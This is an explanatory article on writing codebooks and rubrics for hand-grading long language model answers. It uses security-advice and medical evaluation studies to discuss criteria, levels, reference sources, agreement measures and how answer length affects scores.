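# Codebooks for grading language model answers by hand: three-point scales, yes-or-no labels, notes and new graders

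## What a grading codebook is and why long answers need one

A grading codebook is a written set of rules for judging texts by hand. It lists the criteria, defines the labels for each one, and gives examples and rules for hard cases. Social scientists have used codebooks for decades to sort newspaper articles and interview transcripts. Researchers now also use them to grade answers of several paragraphs from language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

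Long answers need a codebook because, unlike multiple-choice questions, they have no answer key. A long answer may be right in its first paragraph and out of date in its fourth, or correct throughout but missing the one step the user needed, so a grader has to read it and judge how good it is. Graders are also called coders, annotators or raters in papers, and in some studies a language model does the job. If the scores are to reflect more than a grader's personal taste, a second grader who follows the same rules should mostly assign the same labels.

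### One answer, two careful readers

In *Assessment of LLM Responses to End-user Security Questions*, Prakash, Lee and colleagues (2024) put 900 questions to OpenAI's GPT-4, including "What makes for a secure password?" The model recommended mixing uppercase letters, lowercase letters, numbers and special characters, and changing passwords regularly, "especially if there's a chance that your password may have been exposed." Both tips were once standard, but researchers have since found that complexity rules make passwords harder to use and that routine changes don't give the expected protection, except after a breach. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, now recommends neither practice.

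Suppose two security researchers grade this answer for accuracy. One compares each tip with the NIST guidance, finds two that conflict with it, and marks the answer partly accurate. The other marks it accurate, reasoning that extra character types do make a password harder to guess and that the answer mentions changing an exposed password, which is sound advice. Both graders were careful, but they gave "accurate" different meanings, and nobody had told them which one to use.

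The people writing a codebook have to make that choice before grading starts, along with several others that this answer raises. They need to decide whether accuracy means agreement with current official guidance or only the absence of false statements, and whether a sensible qualification makes an outdated rule acceptable. They also need to decide how many outdated tips move an answer down a level, whether it matters if those tips are central to the question, and whether graders may overrule a source from their own expertise. Finally, they need to decide whether a grader who has marked an answer down for outdated advice should mark it down again for lacking the current advice. When Prakash and colleagues later sorted the errors they had found, they treated outdated content as a possible failure of both accuracy and completeness.

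GPT-4's answer to "How do I set up Okta Verify?" is hard to grade for a different reason. It spent two sentences explaining that Okta Verify is an app that confirms a user's identity at login before it gave the setup steps. Some readers would call that helpful context, while others would say that a person who asks how to set up an app presumably knows what it is. The codebook's criterion was whether the initial text responds to the question asked, and by that criterion the answer was not direct.

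Other choices would be defensible in all of these cases. For the published numbers, it matters most that every grader makes the same choice, from the first week to the sixth month, and that outsiders can look it up.

### Levels, labels and the unit of judgement

Graders can record a judgement on an ordinal scale, a set of levels ordered from worse to better. Only the order is guaranteed, so on a three-point scale of minimally, partially and fully accurate, the step from minimal to partial may be much larger or smaller than the step from partial to full. A Likert scale, common in opinion surveys, is an ordinal scale with a verbal anchor at each point, such as "partially agree". A binary label has only two values, such as direct or not direct. A level description states what an answer must be like to receive a given level. In the security study, for instance, an answer was fully accurate only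 if the grader judged all of its information correct.

To find out whether the wording works, researchers have several graders label the same answers and compare the results. The raw percentage of matching labels can mislead. If two graders each pick nine answers in ten at random and call them accurate, and call the rest inaccurate, they will still match on 82 percent of the answers on average. Chance-corrected agreement measures how far graders agree beyond what their label frequencies would produce by luck. Perfect agreement scores 1, the agreement expected from luck scores 0, and anything less scores below 0. The most common measures are kappa and Krippendorff's alpha.

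A codebook must also specify the unit of judgement, which is the piece of text that receives a label. It can be the whole answer, a sentence or a single claim. Graders can easily disagree when they give a long, mixed answer a single label, because each has to decide privately how to weigh the good parts against the bad ones. *CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the choice of unit matters. The study used 100 questions that patients had sent to a health app, with three answers to each, one from physicians and two from language models. Six physicians graded the 300 answers, with three graders for each answer. They sometimes judged the whole text and sometimes one highlighted sentence at a time.

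Physicians agreed more about correctness when they judged sentences than when they judged whole answers. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.74 for whole answers and 0.90 or 0.88 for sentences, depending on how the researchers combined the labels. For relevance, agreement was higher for whole answers, at 0.71 compared with 0.32 and 0.29 for sentences. The reason seems to be, as Bologna and colleagues suggest, that a grader can check one factual sentence against a source, but whether an answer addresses the question depends on how its parts work together. The version of kappa they used tends to run high when one label dominates, so some of the higher sentence-level agreement on correctness may come from most sentences being correct, though the reversal on relevance is harder to attribute to the statistic.

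Sentence grading was also slower, at about 460 seconds per answer compared with 239. Someone also still has to decide how to turn the sentence labels into a grade for the whole answer. In one of the paper's scoring schemes, a single incorrect sentence made the whole answer incorrect. Under that rule, a grader who counted outdated tips as errors would fail the password answer, while a three-point scale would put it in the middle.

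The choice of unit won't help much when graders disagree about what makes an answer good. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 model answers to invented mental-health messages. The psychiatrists shared a calibrated rubric, the scoring part of a codebook, that covered eight factors, but their agreement was still poor. Their intraclass correlation, a measure of how closely numerical ratings match, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, while researchers usually want at least 0.40. They disagreed most about answers to messages on suicide and self-harm. In interviews, each psychiatrist described a coherent clinical philosophy. One put safety first, another put keeping the person engaged first, and the third gave most weight to cultural context.

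Jafari and colleagues conclude that better measurement would not remove this kind of disagreement. A stricter codebook could probably raise the agreement score, for example by requiring every answer to a suicidal message to direct the person to emergency help. But whoever wrote that rule would have taken one side of a professional dispute, and the scores would reflect that view. Password advice is easier to grade, mainly because graders can rely on published guidance that most of them accept.

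### Where codebooks come from

The practice goes back to content analysis, the study of documents by sorting what they contain into categories. Scholars did something similar as early as the 17th century. Mass-produced newspapers created a demand for it in the early 20th, when researchers wanted to count what the press was printing. In 1952 Bernard Berelson defined the method as an "objective, systematic and quantitative description of the manifest content of communication." Objectivity in that sense depends on definitions, because a count of hostile editorials means little if two readers disagree about what makes an editorial hostile. Content analysts therefore wrote their categories down and checked whether different readers applied them the same way. Many have used Krippendorff's alpha for this check since the 1970s.

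Qualitative researchers, who work with interviews and field notes, met the same difficulty when they began analysing material in teams. In 1998 Kathleen MacQueen and colleagues published an influential account of how to develop a codebook for a team. They gave each code six parts: a short name, a brief definition, a full definition, guidance on when to use it, guidance on when not to use it, and examples. The guidance on when not to use a code is easy to leave out, but it may be the most useful part for graders of chatbot answers. For example, the line "do not lower accuracy because something is missing; that belongs under completeness" would settle disputes about which score an omission should lower.

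Team-based researchers also developed a procedure that evaluators of language models have largely adopted. A small group, commonly two to four people, drafts the codebook and tests whether its members agree when they apply it. The members then divide the remaining material among themselves to label.

Interview coders usually judge whether a theme is present, which they can do from the text alone. A grader who judges accuracy has to compare the text with something outside it, so a grading codebook has to specify what to compare it with.

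### The security-advice study in outline

Prakash and colleagues followed the team sequence closely and described it in more detail than most. To find out how well chatbots answer ordinary users' security questions, they gathered 858 questions on seven subjects, including passwords, scams and home networks. Many came from the help pages of government agencies, universities, banks, software companies and security vendors. The team added 42 paraphrases of some of these questions, for a total of 900. GPT-4 answered each one once, in about 335 words on average, so the team had roughly 300,000 words to read and check.

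They found no established codebook for judging security advice to users, so they wrote their own, with four criteria.

| Criterion | What the grader judges | Possible labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How much of the checkable information is correct | Fully, partially or minimally achieved |
| Completeness (the study's word is thoroughness) | How much of the necessary information the answer contains | Fully, partially or minimally achieved |
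| Relevancy | How much of the information bears on the question | Fully, partially or minimally achieved |
| Directness | Whether the opening text responds to the question asked | Direct or not direct |

Five co-authors with backgrounds in computer security graded the answers: two doctoral students, two professors and one industry researcher. Four first graded the same 72 answers over three rounds, until they agreed well enough to work separately. The fifth then joined, and they divided the other 828 answers among themselves. They wrote notes to explain their labels and later used the notes to look for recurring kinds of error. The grading took six months. They also examined 172 answers each from Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama 3, but only on questions where GPT-4 had fallen short, so they published no comparison of the three models' scores.

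GPT-4's answers were fully accurate in 73 percent of cases, complete in 68 percent, relevant in 98 percent and direct in 83 percent. Of the 900 answers, 415 met all four criteria. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so these figures are not a guide to current chatbots. The meaning of each percentage depends on how the codebook describes the levels. The 27 percent of answers that were not fully accurate can include both an answer with one outdated tip and an answer that was wrong throughout.

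### How common written guidelines are

Published research often gives readers far less information. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed how computational linguistics researchers report human evaluation of long generated text. They read 284 conference papers from 2024 and 2025 and coded each by hand, using their own codebook of 37 questions and several explicit rules for hard cases. For example, if a paper described more than one human evaluation, the coder recorded only the first.

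Binary judgements were the most common format, used in 26 percent of the papers. Pairwise comparison, in which a grader picks the better of two answers, and Likert scales each appeared in 22 percent, and numeric scales without verbal anchors appeared in 21 percent. Some papers used more than one format. All of these formats still need definitions. A grader choosing between "correct" and "incorrect" has the same doubts about the password answer as a grader with three levels, but has no middle level for it.

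Of the papers, 98 percent named the qualities that graders judged, but only 52 percent included any guidelines for judging them. A reader of the remaining papers may learn that graders scored "coherence" or "correctness" but not what the graders took those words to mean. Of the papers that used more than one grader, 51 percent reported a figure for agreement. Mei and colleagues considered 20 items worth reporting and would have expected most studies to cover 15 or 16, but the median paper covered 7. Reporting of agreement looks no better in medicine, where Bologna and colleagues found that four of 14 clinical studies with expert graders had reported it.

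These figures could mislead in either direction. Mei and colleagues gave credit for even minimal information, so the share of papers with guidelines good enough to reuse must be lower than 52 percent. But some teams surely wrote guidelines and left them out of the paper. Agreement scores are also less informative when graders settle every label by discussion, so omitting them is not always a fault. Still, the survey shows that readers of about half these papers cannot check what the human scores mean.

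That gap now also affects tests of language model judges, because researchers increasingly test these judges by comparing their labels with human ones. Half of the papers in the hand-coded set also used a language model as a judge. Mei and colleagues found no obviously better documentation in the studies that used human labels to test such judges.

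## Choosing the criteria and the sources graders check against

Prakash and colleagues took most of their criteria from research on information integrity, which concerns whether people can rely on a record when they make decisions from it. *What constitutes information integrity?* (Flowerday and von Solms, 2007) reviews that research with company accounts in mind and compares two lists of criteria. The IT Governance Institute, a professional body, held that information has integrity if it is accurate, complete, current and valid. Bovee and colleagues listed accuracy, completeness, consistency and existence, meaning no false or redundant entries. Neither list includes relevance, because both groups counted it as a separate part of information quality.

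For chatbot answers, the security team kept accuracy, completeness and relevance. Accuracy is the share of checkable information that is correct, completeness is the share of necessary information that is present, and relevance is the share of content that bears on the question. The team added directness because users have limited attention and should get the important information first.

Currency, meaning whether advice is up to date, was a criterion for accounts but not for chatbots. In the institute's list, it would have covered the fault in GPT-4's password answer, which repeated rules that were once standard. Without a separate criterion, graders have to put an outdated tip under accuracy or completeness, and they can reasonably disagree about which.

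The older definitions of completeness also contain two standards that are very different for advice. For Bovee and colleagues, information was complete if it had all required parts or if it had enough for a decision. Someone whose email account has been hacked may be able to act on three good steps, while a full guide lists nine.

*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) defines the criteria differently. Its relevance score measures whether the answer directly addresses the question, so it combines what the security study calls relevancy and directness. The paper counts an answer as complete if it addresses everything the question asks, without checking it against an outside document. An answer to "What makes for a secure password?" could therefore be complete with half of the official advice missing. A reader who compares completeness figures from two studies needs both definitions.

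Jahan and colleagues also offer a reason to give accuracy its own score. They used automated scores for nine qualities to predict which of two answers people had preferred. Coherence had a weight of 0.59 and completeness 0.41, but factuality only 0.05. The automated factuality score was surely noisy, which would lower its weight. Still, a grader who gives one overall mark may well reward coherence and completeness more than accuracy.

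### Assigning each fault to one criterion

If the same fault lowers two scores, readers will think there were two faults. A codebook can prevent most of this with three questions, which graders ask in order about each fault they find:

1. Does the answer state something false or out of date? Lower accuracy, and treat the point as covered when judging completeness.
2. Is a necessary point absent, with nothing in its place? Lower completeness.
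3. Is a correct passage unwelcome? Imagine it at the end of the answer. If it still wouldn't belong there, lower relevancy. If it would be harmless there, the fault is one of directness.

In an invented example, an answer sends the user to a settings menu that the vendor has since moved. The grader lowers the accuracy score because the step is wrong. The missing current menu path is part of the same error, so the grader doesn't lower completeness for it. If the answer also never mentions backup codes, and the sources require them, that is a separate omission, so the grader lowers completeness too.

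GPT-4 put two sentences explaining what Okta Verify is before the setup steps. They count against directness, not relevancy, because they would do no harm as a closing note. A paragraph on the company's history would count against relevancy, because it would be out of place anywhere. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese benchmark of 2,500 medical cases, also separates these two faults. Its general criteria include one item on whether the opening addresses the user's core question and another on redundant or off-topic content.

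The rule fails when an answer opens with something off-topic. The opening lowers relevancy, and because it doesn't respond to the question, the answer is by definition not direct either. It seems better to mark the answer down on both criteria than to call it direct.

If graders treat a wrong point as covered, an answer that gives outdated advice on every necessary point will be rated fully complete and minimally accurate. The completeness score alone therefore doesn't show what share of users got what they needed. A team that wants that figure should count only correct points towards completeness and tell readers that some faults lower both scores. Prakash and colleagues seem closer to this policy, since they treated outdated content as a possible failure of both criteria.

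Moving a fault from completeness to accuracy would change the published figures for those two criteria, but not the number of answers that met all four criteria, since one shortfall is enough to exclude an answer.

### What graders check against

"Checkable" and "necessary" mean little until someone names the documents to check against. Prakash and colleagues chose an average of 1.7 authoritative reference sources for each question. For questions about a product, they used only the official documentation, which makes sense because the vendor decides where the menus are and third-party guides can only repeat that information or become outdated. For open questions, such as how to recognise a scam, no organisation has that kind of authority, so they used several sources. They counted an answer as complete if it covered every aspect found across the sources.

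That last rule makes the score depend heavily on how many sources the team picks. Suppose the question is what to do after losing a phone, and the team finds two guides. This example is invented:

| Point | Source A | Source B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock the phone remotely | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Call the mobile carrier | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Change account passwords | Yes | No | Yes |
| Report the loss to the police | Yes | No | Yes |
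| Erase the phone's data | No | Yes | No |
| Warn contacts about odd messages | No | Yes | No |
| Watch bank statements | No | Yes | No |

Whether an answer counts as complete depends on which sources graders check it against. If source A lists four points and source B lists five, with two in common, there are seven distinct points. An answer that gives only A's four is complete against A, but partially complete against B (two of five) or against both sources together (four of seven). It would be complete again if the team required only the two points on which the sources agree.

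Each added source can only lengthen the list of required points. Graders therefore held answers to open questions, which had several sources, to a stricter standard than answers to product questions, which had one. If GPT-4 looked less thorough on open subjects, some of the gap could come from this rule. A codebook should set the number of sources, or at least a rule for when to stop looking for more, before anyone reads an answer.

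Requiring every point that any source mentions is also a strict reading of "necessary". Zheng and colleagues asked physicians to answer 285 of the study's cases and had other physicians grade the answers against 30 criteria per case. The answers met about 10 of the 30 on average. The criteria also came from physicians, so doctors evidently list far more points for a good answer than they include when writing one. Zheng and colleagues therefore set their threshold for credit at 10 criteria. A security team could similarly have two experts mark which of the seven points a user cannot do without.

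**Outdated and conflicting sources.** One source for the password question might be a bank's help page that still recommends a change every 90 days, while the other is the current NIST guidance. If completeness requires every point in both, a complete answer has to recommend the 90-day change and so loses marks for accuracy. Someone therefore has to remove outdated points from the list before grading starts, and the codebook has to specify which source takes priority. For a product, this would be the vendor's current documentation, and for general advice, the latest guidance from a recognised standards body. If two current sources of equal standing disagree, graders can accept either position without requiring one.

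The security study's grading took six months, and a vendor could redesign an app in that time. Teams should save a dated copy of each source and grade every answer against the version that was current when the model produced the answer. Otherwise, two graders using the same codebook could check the same step against different versions of a page.

Model answers will often include correct content that no source mentions, because references tend to be shorter than the answers. For *WHBench* (2026), a benchmark on women's health, four to six clinicians answered each question independently, in 94 words on average, while typical model answers were 200 to 500 words long. Much of a longer answer won't appear in any single reference, and a grader who treats "not in the source" as "wrong" would penalize the model for writing more.

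Automated checks have the same problem. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, had a language model split medical answers into claims and search for evidence on each one. The model flagged claims as unsupported in 55 percent of ordinary answers, but without an independent check, nobody can tell how many of those flags marked real errors. In a related test, a grading model often marked real studies as fabricated, especially ones published after its training data ended.

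If the question's file has no source for a claim, the grader should therefore look for one elsewhere. If another authoritative document supports the claim, the claim counts as accurate, and the grader adds the document to the file so that the next grader uses it too. The grader should not use the new document to add to the list of necessary points, because that would make the grading stricter for later answers. If the search finds nothing, the grader can leave the claim out of the accuracy judgement and record it as unverified.

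### A separate checklist for each question

The seven points about the lost phone are a checklist. A grader who reads two guides and checks whether an answer covers their content has to make such a list, at least mentally. Some teams write this list for every question in advance and grade against it.

*RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has 2,593 criteria for 101 research requests of the kind people give to AI agents that search the web and write reports. Each request has between 20 and 43 criteria. One expert drafted the request and its criteria, a second reviewed them and worked with the first until they agreed, and a third independently did a final review. The experts knew the subjects they worked on but were not necessarily specialists in them. The criteria cover what the request asked for and what a well-informed reader would expect without asking, such as the side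 effects of a medical treatment.

Every criterion has a weight from −5 to +5. Criteria weighted 4 or 5, positive or negative, are mandatory, and the rest are optional. Negative criteria describe likely failures, such as a factual error or a tangent, and lower the score when the answer contains them. The score is the sum of the weights of the criteria the answer meets, with half credit for those partly met, divided by the sum of all positive weights.

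In an invented checklist for the lost phone, locking the phone is worth 5 points, calling the carrier 4, changing passwords 3, telling the police 2 and warning contacts 1, for a total of 15. An answer that meets only the two mandatory criteria, locking the phone and calling the carrier, scores 9 out of 15, or 60 percent. An answer that covers locking the phone, changing passwords and warning contacts also scores 60 percent, but it lacks the mandatory call to the carrier. Sharma and colleagues likewise observe that 60 percent in their own scores can mean a dangerous gap or merely a lack of polish. The share of mandatory criteria met is worth publishing beside the total.

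HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the best-known medical example. According to Zheng and colleagues, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) explains that each criterion has a weight from −10 to +10 and that graders mark it as met or not met.

*GAPS* (2025), a rival medical benchmark, criticizes HealthBench because physicians wrote and weighted its criteria without formally linking them to guidelines or graded evidence. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a "correct" answer matches official guidance or only the view of the physician who wrote the criterion. GAPS instead generates its criteria automatically from guidelines. A smaller remedy would be to record the source beside each criterion. Someone still has to choose the sources for a checklist,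 but the choice is made at an earlier stage, where a second expert can review it.

The wording of criteria also affects how closely a language model's marks match human marks. When Sharma and colleagues added short examples to their criteria, agreement rose slightly, by 0.01 to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, when each criterion was marked as either met or not met. When they had a language model rewrite and expand the criteria, agreement fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56. They suspect that the rewriting changed the criteria's meaning and emphasis.

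### Cost, comparability and blind spots

Checklists take a long time to write. Sharma and colleagues report more than 2,800 hours of work, or about 28 hours per request. At that rate, checklists for the security study's 858 original questions would take about 24,000 hours, though the real figure would be lower because a question about a lost phone needs a much shorter list than a request for a research report. Zheng and colleagues also needed 8 to 16 physician-hours to write each medical case and its criteria, plus 2 to 4 hours for review, and spent roughly 1.6 million yuan on construction. The time and money are easier to justify when a team expects to grade many models on the same questions, because it writes each list only once.

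A general codebook takes less work to prepare and makes scores easier to compare across subjects. "All checkable information is correct" means the same for a question about scams as for one about routers. A checklist score of 70 percent means the answer met 70 percent of the items one group of experts wrote for that question, and some groups will have written easier items than others. Zheng and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by giving every case 30 criteria. In their pilot, shorter lists missed core content and longer ones included minor details. Using the same number of criteria makes thresholds comparable, but the criteria can still differ in difficulty and importance, and theirs are unweighted.

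The more serious weakness of checklists is that nobody can list every possible mistake in advance. Farrow and colleagues took model answers to questions from HealthBench and two other medical benchmarks and planted one clinical error in a copy of each. A language model then scored both versions against the benchmark's own criteria, and the most common result was a tie. On HealthBench, the original beat the damaged copy 60 percent of the time, counting each tie as half a win, while guessing would give 50 percent. Twelve reviewers, most of them doctors or medical students, examined 117 of the HealthBench pairs, and in 80 percent of their judgements the error could change the diagnosis or treatment.

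Wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds were among the errors the checklists caught least often, because a criterion may require the answer to recommend the right drug, and an answer with a hundredfold overdose still meets it. In security, an answer could likewise cover all seven points about the lost phone but give a scammer's number for the carrier.

In Farrow and colleagues' experiment, criteria specific to a question separated the two versions somewhat better than generic criteria shared across questions, at 0.61 compared with 0.54. A generic demand for correctness gives graders nothing concrete to check, so the result depends on what they happen to know. The graders in this experiment were language models working without sources. A security expert who checks each statement against a document might do much better, but only if the codebook requires that check, because it is easy to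 answer "Is it accurate?" from a general impression.

Checklists also favor longer answers, which have more chances to meet a criterion. Sharma and colleagues found modest correlations between length and score, about 0.24 to 0.28, for two of the three systems they tested. Part of the correlation is deserved, since longer reports often contain more of what the reader needs. The problem is worse for security advice, because a user in a hurry may not reach the seventh point.

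For a study like the security one, a mixed design looks best. Two experts would write a short list of necessary points for each question before reading any answers, and graders would use it only to judge completeness. For accuracy, graders would check each claim in the answer with the reference sources open, so that they might catch errors nobody predicted. This would slow grading, as judging one sentence at a time did for the physicians in Bologna and colleagues' study.

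## Writing three levels for accuracy and completeness

After a team has chosen its sources and decided which score each fault lowers, it must define how good an answer has to be to reach each level. Prakash and colleagues rated an answer fully accurate only if it had no wrong claims, and fully complete only if it had no missing aspects. An answer with even one such fault got the middle level or lower on the corresponding score.

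The team kept its full codebook in a separate online document. Printing the level descriptions in the paper is safer, since links break and readers can't work out what a level requires from its name.

### Two meanings of "complete"

*Accuracy and Reliability of Chatbot Responses to Physician Questions* (Goodman, Patrinely and colleagues, 2023) also used a three-level scale, to grade the completeness of ChatGPT's answers in early 2023, when it ran on GPT-3.5. Thirty-three physicians from 17 specialties wrote questions from their own fields that medical guidelines answered clearly. About half the questions had a yes-or-no or right-or-wrong answer, and the rest needed a description or a list. The physicians then used their own expertise to grade ChatGPT's answers to the questions they had written, 180 answers in all.

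Graders rated accuracy on six levels, from completely incorrect to completely correct, with "approximately equal correct and incorrect" as the third. They rated completeness as incomplete, adequate or comprehensive. An adequate answer addressed all aspects of the question with the minimum information needed, and a comprehensive one also gave information or context "beyond what was expected." The security study had no equivalent of the comprehensive level.

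| What the answer contains | Security study | Goodman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Everything necessary, plus further information or context | Fully complete | Comprehensive |
| Everything necessary and no more | Fully complete | Adequate |
| Only part of what is necessary | Partially or minimally complete | Incomplete |

The physicians rated 53.3 percent of the answers comprehensive, 26.1 percent adequate and 12.2 percent incomplete. They did not grade the remaining 15 answers for completeness because those were completely incorrect. Counting only the top level as complete gives 53 percent. The security study's definition also counts adequate answers as complete, which gives 143 of 180, or 79 percent. Leaving the 15 ungraded answers out of the total raises that to 87 percent. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but differences in how studies count complete answers can also mislead readers who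 compare scores for current models.

"Beyond what was expected" is also hard to apply, because it depends on what the grader expected. One question was whether patients who have had a heart attack should receive a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. ChatGPT said yes, then added how soon to start, what the drug is for and how long to continue. Graders rated the answer comprehensive, though "yes" with a reference to the guideline might have been enough for the physician who asked. In the security study, the additions would not have raised the completeness score, and graders could have lowered the relevancy score if the additions had strayed from the question.

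Two of the physicians independently graded the same answers to 104 further questions, in two sets. Goodman and colleagues measured their agreement with weighted kappa, which counts small disagreements less than large ones. It was 0.7 and 0.6 for accuracy, but 0.5 in both sets for completeness. When the same two physicians graded GPT-4's answers to 44 of the questions, kappa for completeness was 0.01. Most of those answers received grades at or near the top of the scale, and kappa can fall sharply when almost all labels are the same, so the graders may have agreed more often than 0.01 suggests. Because so few answers were incomplete, most of their disagreements were probably about whether an answer was adequate or comprehensive.

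Medical researchers still use these scales. In *Evaluating ChatGPT's Utility in Biologic Therapy for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* (2025), Li, Peng and colleagues had two rheumatologists grade 20 answers from ChatGPT-4o and 20 from Google's "People also ask" feature. ChatGPT averaged 2.88 out of 3 for completeness and Google averaged 1.68. If none of ChatGPT's answers was incomplete, the graders chose "comprehensive" about 88 percent of the time, so some of its lead could come from additional context that patients didn't need. The two systems also answered different lists of questions, and ChatGPT wrote its own list, so the difference in scores doesn't measure answer quality alone.

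Li and colleagues found that answers from both systems required a college graduate's reading ability. A patient might well prefer an adequate answer in plain language to a comprehensive one. For advice to the public, it seems better to define the top level as including all the necessary information and to give no credit for more.

### How answer length affects the top level

A top level that requires every claim to be correct is harder to reach with a long answer, because each additional claim could be wrong. If an answer makes *n* checkable claims, each correct with probability *p*, and errors are independent, the probability that the whole answer is correct is *pⁿ*. The table shows this probability when *p* is 98 percent.

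| Claims in the answer | No wrong claims | One wrong claim | Two or more wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81.7% | 16.7% | 1.6% |
| 20 | 66.8% | 27.2% | 6.0% |
| 40 | 44.6% | 36.4% | 19.0% |

The share of fully accurate answers falls from 0.82 to 0.67 and then to 0.45, although the model is equally reliable on each claim. The same formula can be used to estimate the share of correct claims from the share of fully accurate answers. In the security study, 73 percent of GPT-4's answers were fully accurate. If a typical answer made 20 checkable claims, 98.4 percent of claims would be correct. The figure would be 96.9 percent with 10 claims per answer and 99.2 percent with 40. A reader who sees "73 percent accurate" could easily assume that the model gets far more claims wrong.

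Errors in real answers are correlated. A model that has learned an old version of a settings menu will probably get several steps wrong in the same answer. When errors cluster, more answers have none than if errors were independent. In the extreme case, where every answer is either entirely right or entirely wrong, 98 percent would be fully accurate at any length. For 40-claim answers, the true figure should therefore lie between 45 and 98 percent, depending on how strongly errors cluster.

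Answer length matters most when researchers compare models. Suppose one model writes answers of 10 claims and gets 97 percent of claims right, while another writes answers of 40 claims and gets 99 percent right. If errors are independent, 74 percent of the short answers are fully accurate, compared with 67 percent of the long ones. The second model scores lower even though it makes a third as many errors per claim. This ranking has some basis, since the second model's answers contain slightly more errors on average (0.4 compared with 0.3), but the model gets no credit under accuracy for the 30 additional claims. It may get some under completeness, where longer answers have an advantage. A model that starts writing longer answers can therefore lose accuracy and gain completeness without any change in its knowledge.

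A longer list of necessary points makes the top completeness score less likely, just as a larger number of claims does for accuracy. If a model covers each necessary point with probability 0.95, it will cover all of a two-point list 90 percent of the time and all of a seven-point list 70 percent of the time. That is another reason to settle the length of the list before grading.

A codebook can soften the top level by allowing one trivial slip. In the example with 40 claims, this would raise the share of fully accurate answers from 45 to 81 percent if all the errors were trivial. Length would still affect the score, though less, and the score would separate strong models less well. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily many answers can meet a tolerant standard. The researchers took 270 requests for security and privacy advice from real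 chatbot conversations and gave each one to five newer models ten times. Three language models scored the responses from 1 to 10, using a checklist of yes-or-no items for each request.

GPT-5.5 gave "good enough" responses to 98 percent of the requests, compared with 47 percent for Llama 4, an open-weight model. But GPT-5.5's average score was 8.67 out of 10, so a later model could improve a good deal and barely raise the 98 percent. The difference between this 98 percent and GPT-4's 73 percent does not measure progress, because "good enough" allows faults that "fully accurate" rules out. There is a good case for keeping the top level strict for current models, if the team also publishes the length of the answers.

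### What ends up in the middle level

With a strict top level, the middle level has to hold nearly everything else. The full distributions in the security study show this.

| Criterion | Fully achieved | Partially achieved | Minimally achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 73% | 26% | 1% |
| Completeness | 68% | 30% | 2% |

Graders rated only about nine of the 900 answers minimally accurate and about 18 minimally complete. In practice, they mostly recorded whether an answer was perfect. GPT-4 probably gave few answers that were wrong throughout, but the small number of lowest ratings is weak evidence of this, because a much worse model could also get few of them.

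Suppose a codebook reserves the bottom level for answers in which more than half of the claims are wrong (an invented rule, not the security study's). A model that gets 80 percent of its claims right will average four errors in a 20-claim answer. If the errors are independent, about 1 percent of its answers will be fully accurate, almost 99 percent will be partially accurate, and fewer than one in a thousand will reach the bottom level. For a model that gets 98 percent of its claims right, about a third of the answers will be partially accurate, most of them with a single error, and practically none will reach the bottom level. "Partially accurate" therefore usually means about four errors for the first model and one for the second.

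Short answers get the lowest rating more easily. About 8.3 percent of the answers in Goodman and colleagues' main set were completely incorrect. In another set, ChatGPT put a melanoma at stage IA when it was stage IB. The one-sentence answer made no other claim that could earn partial credit.

The problem is in the definition, so more careful graders won't solve it. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) makes a related argument about social scientists who use language models to sort texts into categories. In simulations, poorly defined categories biased the final estimates, and neither more accurate labelling nor later statistical correction was enough to remove the bias. Likewise, even if two graders agree perfectly on which answers are "partially accurate", readers can't tell from that label whether an answer got a menu name wrong or gave advice that could cost someone their savings.

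### Separating the lower levels by severity

Graders may take severity into account even when the scale doesn't mention it. One neurologist asked ChatGPT how long a certain stroke patient should take two anti-clotting drugs. ChatGPT answered at least a year, and the answer was rated completely incorrect. Asked again 11 days later, it cited guidelines recommending 90 days and received full marks. The first answer named the same drugs as the second, aspirin and clopidogrel, but was wrong about the duration, which was what the question asked. Its grade makes sense, but the six-point scale describes proportions of correct and incorrect content, so a more literal grader could have chosen the second or third level.

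A severity rule makes this judgement explicit. The checklist weights used by Sharma and colleagues are a possible starting point. They penalise errors most heavily when they make a response actively harmful or invalidate its reasoning. Significant errors that lead to poor but not fundamentally harmful advice get medium penalties, and minor issues that leave the core of the response intact get the lightest. A security team could use the most heavily penalised errors to define "minimally accurate" and put answers with only lesser errors in the middle level.

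Graders also need to decide how serious an error is. NYU's *AI advice in the real world*, from the team behind the security study and a later one on abuse, suggests asking, "What happens if the user actually follows this advice?" Someone who changes a sound password every 90 days loses some time and may choose weaker passwords. Someone who calls a scammer's number after losing a phone could lose their savings. Graders who only count errors would rate an answer with two outdated password tips below an answer whose single error is the scammer's number.

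The later study, *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, suggests that graders can judge harm fairly consistently. Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) graded answers to people whose partners use technology to watch, harass or control them. They kept three levels for accuracy and completeness and added a separate label, safe or not safe, for whether following the answer could endanger the user. On 30 trial answers, two graders reached a kappa of 0.73 for safety and 0.75 for completeness, so judging harm was apparently no harder than judging what was missing. However, the sample is small, and the danger is unusually concrete in this field.

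### Contradictions, ineffective advice and omissions

Severity alone doesn't show what kind of mistake a model makes. A grader may lower the accuracy score because a source contradicts a claim or because generally true advice wouldn't work in the user's situation. In the abuse study, Prakash and colleagues defined accuracy as the extent to which information is verifiably correct and relevant, so both faults counted. On 21 occasions a model recommended a VPN against spyware, account hijacking or online harassment. A VPN does hide a user's internet address, but that does nothing about spyware already on the phone.

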